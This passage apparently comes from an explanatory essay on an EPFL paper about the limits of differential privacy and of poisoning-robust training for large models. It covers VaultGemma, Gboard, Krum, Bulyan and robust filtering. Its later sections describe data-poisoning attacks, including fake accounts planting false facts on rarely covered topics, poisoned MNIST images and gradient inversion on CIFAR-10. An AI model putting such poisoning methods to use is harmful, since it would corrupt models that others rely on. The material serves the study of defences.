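Training repeats this step many times on the same data, and each repetition reveals a little more about it. Under the simplest rule, the epsilons of the steps add up, so a total ε of 1 over 10,000 steps leaves 0.0001 for each, which would require about 10,000 times as much noise per step. With Gaussian noise, a more careful calculation reduces that factor to about √10,000, or 100. In the trillion-parameter example, the error at each step would then rise from 0.7% of Δ to about 70%.

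However, the noise has a mean of zero, so it pushes the parameters in unrelated directions from one step to the next, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction. Over 10,000 similar steps, the useful part adds up 10,000-fold and the noise only about 100-fold. If the gradient never changed, this would offset the extra noise, and repetition would not reduce accuracy. Real gradients change as the model learns, so only part of the extra noise is offset.

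*Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) reports that models still learned even though the noise was typically several orders of magnitude larger than the gradient. The paper attributes this to the useful gradients lying in a small number of directions, while the noise was spread over all directions. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) measured a similar pattern in an image classifier, whose gradients had an effective dimension of about 11 before the noise was added and 197 after.

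Such structure may offer a way around the theorem. *Privately Learning Subspaces* (2021) states that the lower bounds hold only for "high-entropy" data, roughly data that vary in many directions. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) proves that the error need not grow with dimension for certain convex problems, whose loss is shaped like a bowl. But it notes that the worst-case error does grow with dimension when the parameters must stay within a bounded region, even if the gradients lie in few directions. Training a large language model is not a convex problem, so neither result settles whether its error grows with dimension.

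*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a newer theorem about DP-SGD itself. When training makes one pass through shuffled data in M steps, either the noise multiplier is at least 1/√(2 ln M), or an attacker who sees every update has a substantial advantage over guessing. With 100,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.21. Below it, the attacker could tell whether a given record was in the data with an error rate of at most about 27%, compared with 50% for guessing.

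In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy considerably. VaultGemma's noise multiplier is nearly three times the threshold, although its training made several passes over the data. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the loss of accuracy more to the assumption that the attacker sees every update than to the algorithm. Someone who has only the finished model sees much less, but no one has turned that into an equally general privacy guarantee.

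### The strongest private language models

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that the largest privately trained models in early 2025 had hundreds of millions of parameters. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise to find the best use of a given amount of computation. The best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Extra computation sometimes barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted weaker privacy (a larger ε).

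Google used these findings to build VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025. The model was trained on about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), this took nearly half the computation needed to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, although VaultGemma is only an eighth of the size.

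The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google's researchers tested about a million training passages and found none that VaultGemma had memorised, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. Accuracy was clearly lower than that of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% | About 25% |
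| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% | 25% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given | 33% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% | About 0% |

In the blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compared its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Newer data and training methods account for part of Gemma 3's advantage over it. The accuracy loss is largest on general knowledge, as Feldman's theory would predict, because a private model cannot reliably reproduce a fact that appears only once in its training data.

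Private training also affects what a model does when it lacks a fact. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. For AI topics that were new to the model, an automated checker found 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before this training, the figure was 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable about those topics.

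The private models generated false statements instead of simply omitting what they had failed to learn. Human judges also found that the source articles supported fewer of the claims in the private models' output. The gaps in the automated scores were modest, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant when Ramesh and colleagues averaged the scores by topic.

No larger language model seems to have been trained privately from scratch since VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presented VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale, and Ramesh and colleagues used it to represent private pretraining in September. VaultGemma has a billion parameters, about a thousandth of the EPFL paper's trillion, and frontier models have become much more capable since its release.

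VaultGemma also doesn't provide the user-level guarantee that the theorem is about. It protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Google treated repeated copies of a sequence as separate units. Someone whose writing fills ten sequences, about 7,500 words, gets only ε = 20 under the simple adding rule, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 500 million. Sinha and McKenna agree that user-level protection would be better where developers can match data to users. Developers usually can't tell who wrote what on the open web.

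Phone keyboards come closer to the definition, because each device usually belongs to one person. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how Google trains language models for its Android keyboard, Gboard, with protection for everything a device contributes. A new English model had a privacy budget a third the size of its predecessor's. By a standard conversion, the new budget corresponds to ε of about 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one and corrected its suggestions about as often.

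Gboard's models show that strong privacy and useful accuracy can go together, but on a small scale. The models have at most 10 million parameters, and one of the English models learned from 11.8 million devices. That model therefore learned from more devices than it has parameters, while the EPFL researchers worry about models with more parameters than people contributing data.

### Reassurances that the paper rejects

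El-Mhamdi and colleagues also criticise several techniques that companies and researchers describe as private. One is federated learning, in which phones keep their data and send only gradients to a server. It aims to produce as good a model as central training would, so if good models memorise their training data, a federated one will too. Encryption can hide each person's gradient from the server, but it doesn't change what the finished model memorises.

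Google's practice supports this objection. Its older keyboard system combined federated learning with added noise and a technique that hid individual gradients from the server. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data, which only approved programs in secure hardware can read. This hardware limits who can see the data during training, but Google still needs the noise to limit what the finished model can reveal.

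El-Mhamdi and colleagues also criticize privacy guarantees that apply to single words. Suppose each word has a guarantee of ε = 3 and someone mentions the same secret five times in their emails. Under the simple adding rule, the combined guarantee is ε = 15, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of e¹⁵, more than 3 million. They acknowledge that better accounting gives a smaller ε, but the guarantee still weakens quickly with repetition. They make a related complaint about Apple's iOS 10, which by their account used ε = 14, allowing a factor of about 1.2 million for a single use.

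A large ε gives a weak privacy guarantee, but it doesn't prove that an attack will work. Differential privacy is defined for the worst possible data and a very well-informed attacker, so a system with a large ε may leak little in practice. VaultGemma's memorisation test provides evidence about actual leakage that no ε can replace. But a company that relies on such tests is no longer relying on the mathematical guarantee, and should say so.

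The paper is also right about the limits of private fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on web data and training it privately on a smaller, more sensitive dataset. This protects only the smaller dataset, and anything the base model memorised earlier remains in the model. The *VaultGemma* report makes the same objection and warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

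The fact that web data were already public answers the privacy objection for an encyclopedia article, but not for a leaked letter or an old forum post that its writer expected a few dozen people to read. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that training a public model on text meant for a narrower audience violates the writer's expectations, even if the text is accessible. Private fine-tuning may still be the right tool for a hospital that wants to protect its own records, as long as nobody extends the privacy claim to the base model.

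Privacy reduces accuracy even in this more limited task. *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that private fine-tuning can lower scores on standard language tests by several points, even when developers train only small adapters to keep the dimension down. The loss was greater in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), which tested DP-SGD by training a 3-billion-parameter model to learn which of two answers people prefer. The model favoured the preferred answer 64% of the time after ordinary training, but 55% of the time after private training at ε = 16, which took six times as long.

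### Secrets in other people's data

The paper's deepest objection is that removing a person's own data doesn't remove what others have written about them, which would be true even if private training didn't reduce accuracy. Parents discuss a child's illness by email, a careless employee reveals a company's plans, and rumours about a celebrity spread through thousands of posts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite the Golden State Killer, a murderer whom the police identified through relatives' DNA although his own was not on record. They want researchers to treat privacy as a collective problem, and point to "correlated" versions of differential privacy that take such connections into account.

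Defenders of differential privacy can answer that it guarantees only that a person will be about as well off whether or not they contribute their own data. It was never meant to hide facts that others reveal. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums even if that smoker took no part. The study has harmed the smoker, but a definition of privacy that ruled out such harm would make it impossible to learn anything about people.

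Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. Developers want this for facts like the capital of France, but it does not protect a widely repeated rumour. Counting copies cannot separate common knowledge from gossip, because whether something is a secret depends on who was meant to hear it.

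Differential privacy gives some protection to secrets that only a few people hold. If a secret appears in the data of k people, the guarantee for all of them together is roughly k times ε. With ε = 0.1 and ten people, the total is 1, which is still meaningful. With VaultGemma's ε of 2 and five sequences, the total is 10, which allows those sequences to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000. A developer could choose a smaller ε, but protecting ten people's data as strongly as one person's requires about ten times as much noise, or ten times as many contributors.

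The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the usual assumption of independent records is fragile for ordinary text. For the EPFL argument, this means a user-level guarantee is not enough to keep a person's secrets safe. However, this objection doesn't strengthen Theorem 1, and it would apply equally to a small model.

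## Poisoning an average when honest people disagree

To change what a model learns, an attacker has to move the average that training computes. In robust mean estimation, N people each submit a vector of d numbers, and up to f of them are malicious and may submit anything. The task is to estimate the average of the honest people's vectors without knowing who is honest. Theorem 2 of the EPFL paper gives a lower bound on the error of every method, and this bound increases as honest people disagree more.

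The problem is fairly easy when each person submits a single number. If eight honest people submit 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the mean and the median (the middle value) are both 5. A ninth person who submits a million raises the mean to about 111,000 but leaves the median at 5. Three such liars would move the median only to 6. As long as honest people are in the majority, liars cannot push the median outside the range of honest values. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that when honest values follow a bell curve, the median's error is roughly proportional to the share of liars, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. With 1% liars, the error is about 0.013 standard deviations.

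The median has a drawback even when everybody is honest. If eight people submit 0 and two submit 10, the mean is 2 but the median is 0, the same as it would be if the two had not taken part.

### Choosing vectors by distance

A gradient is a vector with many coordinates, so a set of gradients has no obvious middle value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if a rule adds up the vectors with any fixed, non-zero weights, a single malicious participant who knows the other vectors can force any result.

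A natural alternative is to pick the submitted vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This withstands one attacker but not two. Suppose the honest values are 4, 5, 6 and 8. One attacker submits 1,000, which raises the average of all six values far above the honest ones. The other submits 204.6, which is exactly that average, so the rule picks it.

Blanchard and colleagues' solution, Krum, scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants, and picks the vector with the lowest score. With honest values of 4, 5, 6 and 8 and one attacker at 294, each score uses two neighbours. The score of 5 is 1 + 1 = 2, the other honest scores are 5, 5 and 13, and the attacker's is about 165,000. Krum therefore picks 5, which is close to the honest mean of 5.75.

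Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum keeps training on course if 2f + 2 is less than n, the honest participants all draw their data from the same source, and their gradients are accurate enough. The accuracy condition is strict. With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one must be less than about 5% of the true gradient's length. Participants can halve this distance by computing each gradient from four times as much data, but the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches its goal, so the condition becomes harder to meet.

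*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* identified another weakness, which gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly on every coordinate or greatly on just one. In a model with a million parameters, two honest vectors that differ by 1 on every coordinate are 1,000 apart. If an attacker copies one of them and changes a single coordinate by 1,000, the copy is no farther from the original than the other honest vector is, yet that one wrong parameter may be enough to ruin the model.

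The remedy in that paper, Bulyan, repeatedly runs a rule such as Krum to select a group of vectors. For each coordinate, it then averages the selected values closest to the median. According to the paper, the attacker's leeway is on the order of √d under the earlier rules and 1/√d under Bulyan. Bulyan blocks the attack on a single coordinate, but it still relies on honest people having similar gradients.

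### Why agreement makes security possible

When honest people draw their data from the same source, their gradients differ only by chance. These differences shrink as each person supplies more data, which makes attackers' gradients easier to tell apart from honest ones.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the best error that anyone can hope for in this case. If N people each have m items of data and a share α of the people are malicious, the error is of the order of

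(1/√m) × (α + 1/√N)

If 10% of 1,000 people are malicious and each person provides 100 items, the error is about 0.013 times the spread of a single item, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 items each, it falls to about 0.0013. The part of the error caused by the attackers shrinks too, so enough data can make it as small as the developer likes.

More data doesn't remove fundamental heterogeneity, such as the disagreement over tennis players.

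El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) quantified this contrast in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*. They studied computers that learn together without a trusted server, each from its own data, while an attacker controls f of them and can delay messages. They measure heterogeneity by K, the largest difference between any two honest computers' true gradients at the same parameter values. When the data come from one source, training can bring the average honest gradient as close to zero as the developer wishes, whatever the attacker does. When the sources differ, training can only guarantee that this gradient is no larger than C × K, where C depends on f. Even if every message arrives on time, C cannot be less than f/h, where h is the number of honest computers. If the attacker controls 10 computers and 90 are honest, the guaranteed limit cannot be below about 11% of K.

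One of their methods finds the most tightly clustered group of n − f vectors and averages it. The result is close to the best possible when nearly everyone is honest, but a direct search is impractical for large groups because there are about 17 trillion ways to leave 10 vectors out of 100. Their other method, the trimmed mean, drops the f highest and f lowest values on each coordinate and averages the rest. It is much faster to compute and tolerates more attackers, but its guaranteed error is larger by a factor that grows as √h.

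Defending against attackers also takes more computing time when participants have different data. In image classification experiments with protection against one attacker, the clustering method slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when all participants drew on the same data, and by almost 3 when they did not.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt the limit from the 2020 paper to a single round of averaging. Suppose that nobody's vector is longer than Δ. For every averaging rule, there is some set of N vectors, and some choice of N − f honest people among them, for which

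squared error > f² × Δ² / (2 × (N − f)²)

The proof needs only one example. Let u be any vector of length 1. Suppose that N − f people submit −Δu and the other f submit +Δu, where f < N/2.

If the people at +Δu are the liars, everyone honest is at −Δu, and the honest mean is −Δu.

But the people at +Δu may be honest, while f of those at −Δu are lying. The honest group then has N − 2f people at −Δu and f people at +Δu, so its mean is

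−Δu + (2f / (N − f)) × Δu

The submitted vectors are the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer. The two honest means are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so any answer has an error of at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of the cases. The square of this error is twice the figure in the theorem, so the proof establishes slightly more than the theorem states. Choosing the answer at random would not help, because the average distances to the two means still add up to at least the gap between them.

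Eight of ten people might submit −1 and the other two +1. If the two are trolls, the average of the honest submissions is −1. If the two are honest and two of the eight are trolls, it is −0.5. A developer who answers −0.75 is off by 0.25 in either case, and no other answer guarantees a smaller error.

The median gives −1, which is right in one case and wrong by 0.5 in the other. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* requires a rule's error to be proportional to the disagreement among honest people, which forces the same choice. If the eight are the honest people, they agree perfectly, so the rule has to return their value. But it must return that value even when there is an honest minority, which then bears the whole error.

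### How large is the error?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply the theorem to a model with d = 10¹² parameters when one user in a thousand is malicious. They take Δ to be √d, which is a million. Since f/(N − f) is 1/999, the error is at least about 1,000, and they report the squared error as 10⁶.

As in the privacy example, the lower bound of 1,000 on the error is only 0.1% of Δ, about the same as the share of malicious users. If the developer shortens every vector longer than Δ to length Δ and then takes the ordinary mean, f attackers can move the result by at most 2fΔ/N, or 2,000 in this example. In the worst case, the best possible rule is therefore only about twice as good as this crude defence.

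The harm also depends on where the error falls. An overall error of 1,000 would be disastrous if it all fell on one coordinate where honest values are near 1, and a rule that uses only distance may allow this. But the theorem doesn't show that this is unavoidable. If a developer knows that honest values on a coordinate lie between −1 and 1, a median or a cap keeps the result in that range too. The proof's example could put the whole error on one coordinate only if honest people had values of plus and minus a million there.

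If every honest value lies between −1 and 1, the same minimum error of 1,000 can still apply, but it amounts to an error of 0.001 on each of the trillion coordinates. The example then requires two groups of people with opposite values on every coordinate, and real people rarely disagree so completely.

Malicious users may be far more common than one in a thousand, the rate that gives the 0.1% floor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call that rate extremely optimistic, given how many fake accounts exist. If one user in ten is malicious, the floor is 11% of Δ, and if one in three is, it is 50%.

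Honest gradients also partly cancel each other, which worsened the trade-off for privacy too. If the honest average is only 1% as long as Δ, one malicious user in a thousand can cause an error 10% as large as the average. One in a hundred can cause an error as large as the average itself, enough to cancel it. These figures don't measure how much a wrong average damages the finished model.

### Measuring disagreement

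Theorem 2 takes the size of the disagreement as given, but K, the earlier measure of it, can be infinite even for very simple problems. Suppose a model fits the line y = θx to two people's data. One person has the point x = 1, y = 0, which gives a gradient of θ. The other has x = 0, y = 1, which gives a gradient of 0 whatever θ is. The difference between the gradients grows without limit as θ does, so K is infinite and a guarantee of C × K gives no finite bound.

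This criticism comes from within the EPFL group. In September 2023, four months after the revised paper, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues wrote in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity* that the established lower bounds were "essentially vacuous" under heterogeneity and differed greatly from experimental results. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the paper about large AI models.

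In one of their experiments, seven honest participants each held a single, different data point, while three malicious ones tried four well-known attacks. A robust form of gradient descent still learned the task, a result the earlier theory could not explain.

Allouah and colleagues replaced K with two numbers, G and B. They assume that the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean is at most

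G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)²

G measures the disagreement that remains when training reaches the honest optimum, where the mean gradient is zero. B allows disagreement to grow as the model moves away from that point. They proved that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee unless the malicious share, f/n, is below 1/(2 + B²). Below that threshold, the loss that honest people suffer must exceed the lowest possible loss by at least

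f × G² / (8μ × (n − (2 + B²) × f))

in the worst case, where μ describes how sharply the loss curves. They also showed that a robust version of gradient descent achieves an error of the same order.

This result supports the EPFL argument in one respect, because an honest majority is no longer enough. The threshold is a quarter of the participants if B² is 2 and a tenth if B² is 8. But when attackers are rare, the unavoidable harm is small unless G is large. With one malicious participant in a thousand and B² = 2, it is about a thousandth of G²/(8μ).

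G combines the disagreement over all coordinates. In a model with a trillion parameters, G could be a million even if people differed by only about 1 on each parameter. The proofs of the lower bound and of Theorem 2 both put all of that disagreement in a single direction. If real disagreement is spread over many directions, a better defence may exist.

### Errors that need not grow with dimension

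Statisticians have found such defences. Diakonikolas and Kane first explain why simpler methods fail. Taking the median of each coordinate can produce an error of the order of ε√d, where ε is the share of corrupted vectors and d is the number of coordinates. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, can produce an error of the same order. With ε = 0.001 and a trillion parameters, ε√d is 1,000, the same as in the EPFL example.

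Removing vectors that are too long doesn't solve the problem either. If honest values have a standard deviation of 1 on each coordinate, a typical honest vector is about a million away from the mean. Attackers can place all their vectors at that same distance in one direction, and none looks unusual individually.

However, the attackers have to act together, because their effects would mostly cancel if they chose random directions. Suppose 0.1% of the vectors are malicious and the attackers want to shift the average by 1 in some direction. Their vectors must lie about 1,000 away in that direction, which adds about 1,000 to the variance there. Honest people contribute a variance of only 1, so the attack is conspicuous.

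The filtering method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe looks for this pattern. It finds the direction in which the vectors vary most. If the variance there is no larger than honest people would produce, the ordinary average is accurate, and the method returns it. Otherwise it removes vectors at the extremes of that direction, or gives them less weight, and repeats the process. This removes some honest vectors, but it removes more malicious ones.

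Attackers who want to escape the filter can add only about as much variance as honest people do. In this example, they can be about 32 away, which shifts the average by about 0.03. More generally, if honest people's standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the error from poisoning is of the order of σ√ε, whatever the dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane note that no method that relies only on this limit on variance can reduce the error by more than a constant factor.

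This does not contradict Theorem 2, because the two results make different assumptions about honest people. In the EPFL example with an honest minority, people differ greatly, but only along one direction. Their standard deviation in that direction is about 63,000, so σ√ε is about 2,000, which is consistent with the floor of 1,000. For real gradients, the important question is how much of people's disagreement lies along the same direction.

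### Does this need more people than parameters?

A defender of the EPFL argument could reply that these methods need too many people. The theorem Diakonikolas and Kane give for this case requires about d/ε vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a trillion parameters and ε = 0.001, that is 10¹⁵ vectors, a million times as many as a billion people could supply.

Later versions of the result are less demanding. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) uses a form in which the error is of the order of

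σ × (√(r/N) + √ε)

plus a small term for the chance of failure. Here σ is the standard deviation in the direction where people differ most, and r is the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance in that direction. It roughly counts the directions in which people differ substantially. If they differ equally in all directions, r equals d, and if they differ in only one, it is 1.

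The term √(r/N) comes from sampling and would be there even without attackers. A billion honest people are a sample of everyone who might have taken part, so their average differs somewhat from the whole population's. Theorem 2 is about the distance to the average of the honest people who did take part, and that distance doesn't include this sampling error. So a shortage of people doesn't show that poisoning will succeed.

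The formula can be applied to a billion people with one poisoner in a thousand. Suppose that honest vectors typically lie a million away from their mean, as in the EPFL example. The sampling error is then about 32 however the variation is distributed, but the error from poisoning changes a great deal:

| Effective rank | Standard deviation in the widest direction | Error from poisoning, ignoring constants |
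|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

When the effective rank is a trillion, the total error is about 32, far below the 1,000 of the EPFL example, even though there are a thousand parameters for every person. When the effective rank is 10, filtering helps little, and the simple cap on length gives a better guarantee, with an error of about 2,000. Filtering starts to give the better guarantee at an effective rank of a few hundred.

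Fewer directions are therefore worse for security if the total disagreement stays the same, even though they seemed to help with privacy. The image classifier whose gradients had an effective dimension of about 11 is a reason for caution, although that measurement did not compare different people's gradients. A developer would need to measure how much gradients vary between people, and in how many directions, before relying on the better rows of the table.

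The guarantee also depends on how the honest vectors are distributed. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023) proves that if they follow a bell curve, the √ε in the formula becomes ε. With one poisoner in a thousand, the error from poisoning falls from about 0.03σ to 0.001σ. Bell curves produce very few extreme values, so the filter can be much stricter without excluding honest people.

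Computation is a more practical obstacle. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues wrote that the first efficient algorithms of this kind needed far too much data and time to be useful in high dimensions. Their improved versions performed well on synthetic and real data. But if a billion people each supplied a gradient for a trillion-parameter model, the gradients would contain 10²¹ numbers, and training would need a new set at every step.

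### Honest people who look like attackers

The more serious reply to these results concerns unusual people. Diakonikolas and Kane give an extreme example in which robust estimation is impossible even with one number per person. A share ε of the honest values equal x, the true mean, and no other value appears twice. Without attackers, anyone could find the mean by waiting for a repeated value. But an attacker who can replace a share ε of the data can replace the repeated values, and the remaining data don't reveal the mean.

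Less extreme cases explain why the error is σ√ε and not smaller. If σ is 1, an honest group that makes up a thousandth of the population can be about 32 away from everyone else without exceeding the limit on variance. Removing that group shifts the average by about 0.03. If the group is 10,000 away instead, it alone raises σ to about 316, and removing it shifts the average by 10. A rule that keeps the group also keeps attackers who imitate it.

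El-Mhamdi and colleagues believe that language data are of this difficult kind. Word frequencies have a heavy tail, much like the long tail in Feldman's theory, and each person's sample is small. If one user in a thousand writes in a regional language that nobody else uses, those users' gradients will be similar to each other and differ sharply from everyone else's on the parameters that matter for that language. A thousand fake accounts pushing one slogan would produce much the same pattern.

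This makes it plausible that σ is large for language models, but it doesn't prove it. Even though word frequencies have a heavy tail, gradients might vary only moderately from one person to the next, particularly if the developer caps the gradients' length. The statistical results also allow for differences between people, because they treat each person's vector as a random draw from a varied population and count disagreement as part of the variance. The objection that real users don't share one source of data is therefore much stronger against Krum than against these methods. The methods do require that no small honest group lies too far from the rest.

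Filtering out such a group is a moral problem as well as a statistical one. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* acknowledges that its methods may discard minorities with very different views, and describes a trade-off between inclusivity and robustness. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) write that removing outliers in content moderation or language processing arguably means ignoring minorities' views, which "would be highly unethical". They also point out that where no ground truth exists, an attacker can always claim that their data are honest.

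A developer with outside information can sometimes separate the two groups. The speakers of a regional language might have accounts that are many years old, or publishers might vouch for their texts. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that the developer sees only the vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying who supplies data, ideally with proof that each account belongs to a different person. A check like this is essential if fake accounts become the majority, since no rule based only on the vectors can then identify the honest group.

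A developer might not want even a perfect estimate of the honest average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that real people also write hate speech and spread misinformation, sometimes because a disinformation campaign has persuaded them. Robust averaging counts these people as honest and preserves their influence. It also gives little weight to important subjects that few people write about, such as a distant genocide or a new disease in its first weeks.

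## From a poisoned average to a poisoned model

Theorem 2 matters for AI models only if training a model securely is at least as hard as averaging securely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues support this premise with the squared-distance loss, for which the best model is the mean. If each person's data consist of one vector, the average loss of the honest people for a model with parameters θ is

average loss = lowest possible average loss + (distance from θ to the honest mean)²

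An attacker who shifts the estimated mean by some distance therefore adds the square of that distance to honest people's average loss. This rules out a training method that is secure for every learning problem, but language modelling may not be one of the problems that are hard to secure. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also hard in general, but it is easy if the cities all lie along one road.

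Language modelling does involve some averaging. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable probability for completing the tennis sentence with "Roger Federer". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Under this loss, the best value for the adjustable probability is the share of people who wrote "Roger Federer", which is a mean of zeros and ones. If 1% of the contributors lie, they can move it by only about one percentage point.

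Subjects that few people write about are much easier to poison. If three honest people have named the mayor of a village and ten fake accounts name somebody else, the best fit to the data gives the false name a probability of 10/13, or 77%. Text from a billion other people about other things doesn't change this. The attack succeeds because there is little honest data on the subject, and it doesn't depend on the model's number of parameters.

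Real language models use the same parameters for many contexts, so an error in the parameters is harder to interpret. In the squared-distance problem, a given distance from the honest mean always does the same harm, but in a neural network it may do a great deal of harm or none. Two networks can have very different parameters and behave identically, because swapping two neurons along with their connections reorders the parameters without changing the output.

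### Why noise is less harmful than poison

Ordinary training already tolerates inaccurate gradients, and private training can work even when the noise is far larger than the gradient, so a slightly wrong average may not seem worth worrying about.

But noise largely cancels out over many steps, whereas an attacker can keep pushing in the same direction. In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the average gradient is twice the distance from θ to 5. Suppose noise randomly adds 2 to the gradient or subtracts 2 from it at every step. If the developer moves θ by a tenth of the gradient each time, θ ends up wandering around 5, typically about 0.33 away. Moving θ by a hundredth of the gradient reduces this distance to about 0.1. But if an attacker subtracts 2 from the gradient every time, θ settles at 6, however small the steps are.

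This answers the objection for attackers who can send gradients. Someone who can only contribute data has less control, because the gradient from a piece of data changes as the model learns. Once a model predicts a planted sentence with near certainty, that sentence produces hardly any gradient. The EPFL argument therefore also needs a reason to think that false data can do what false gradients can.

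### Turning false gradients into false data

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this for a class of simple models. They studied personalised learning, in which each user has their own model and the system also maintains a global one. The loss measures how well each personal model fits its user's data and adds a penalty for each personal model's distance from the global one. When the penalty is the squared distance and every user has supplied plenty of data, the global model is close to the average of the personal models.

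According to their theorem, a malicious user who could steer the global model to some target by sending false gradients could also bring it as close to that target as they like by supplying false data. The proof first replaces the false gradient with a false personal model that exerts the same pull on the global model. It then replaces the false personal model with the answers that somebody with that model would give to a large number of questions. In the three-person example, if the system inferred each person's number from their answers, the attacker would only have to answer consistently as if their number were 294.

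This works because anyone who supplies enough data eventually gets a personal model that matches their preferences, whatever other people do. Honest users would want this guarantee, but it also lets an attacker install any personal model they choose.

The theorem requires a convex loss, a constant step size and false gradients that settle towards a limit. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that two standard methods have the property the proof needs: linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and logistic regression, which turns such a sum into the probability of a yes-or-no answer. Deep neural networks generally lack the property, partly because their neurons are interchangeable. But the theory essentially covers training a network's last layer while the others are fixed, provided the attacker can find inputs that produce any chosen signal at that layer.

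The theorem also puts no limit on the amount of false data. In linear regression, one data point is always enough, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of users, N, and its answer in proportion to N², so a basic check for outliers could catch it. An attacker who uses only data points of normal size needs on the order of N² of them, which is about 100 million for 10,000 users, ignoring constants.

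In this setting, the limits on robust averaging apply even when the attackers can only submit data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested an attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker wanted the model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, and every 9 as a 0. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each. With 2,000 poisoned images, the attacker made the model adopt the false labels completely. The poisoned images were random patterns, with some pixel values that no real image could have. An attack limited to valid pixel values was equally effective but needed significantly more images.

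The global model in this test had no real defence, because a squared penalty lets a single user pull on the model without limit. When the researchers used the unsquared distance instead, which caps each user's pull, the false-gradient version of the attack failed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that undefended averaging is fragile than that poisoning can't be stopped.

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) considers training with stronger defences, and proves that the leading methods for resisting false gradients also give optimal protection against poisoned data. This means no defence can do substantially better by exploiting the fact that attackers can submit only data. The proof covers attackers who want to do general damage, and losses whose gradient is small only when the loss is close to its minimum. It doesn't cover attackers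 who want one specific false answer, which a propagandist is more likely to want.

### Poisoned images against neural networks

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whether false data can imitate false gradients in neural networks, where the equivalence theorem doesn't apply. They trained networks to sort the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. At each training step, a simulated attacker computed a harmful gradient and searched for images that would produce a similar one, a process called gradient inversion. The search may have no exact solution, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of only 3,072 numbers and a network usually has far more parameters.

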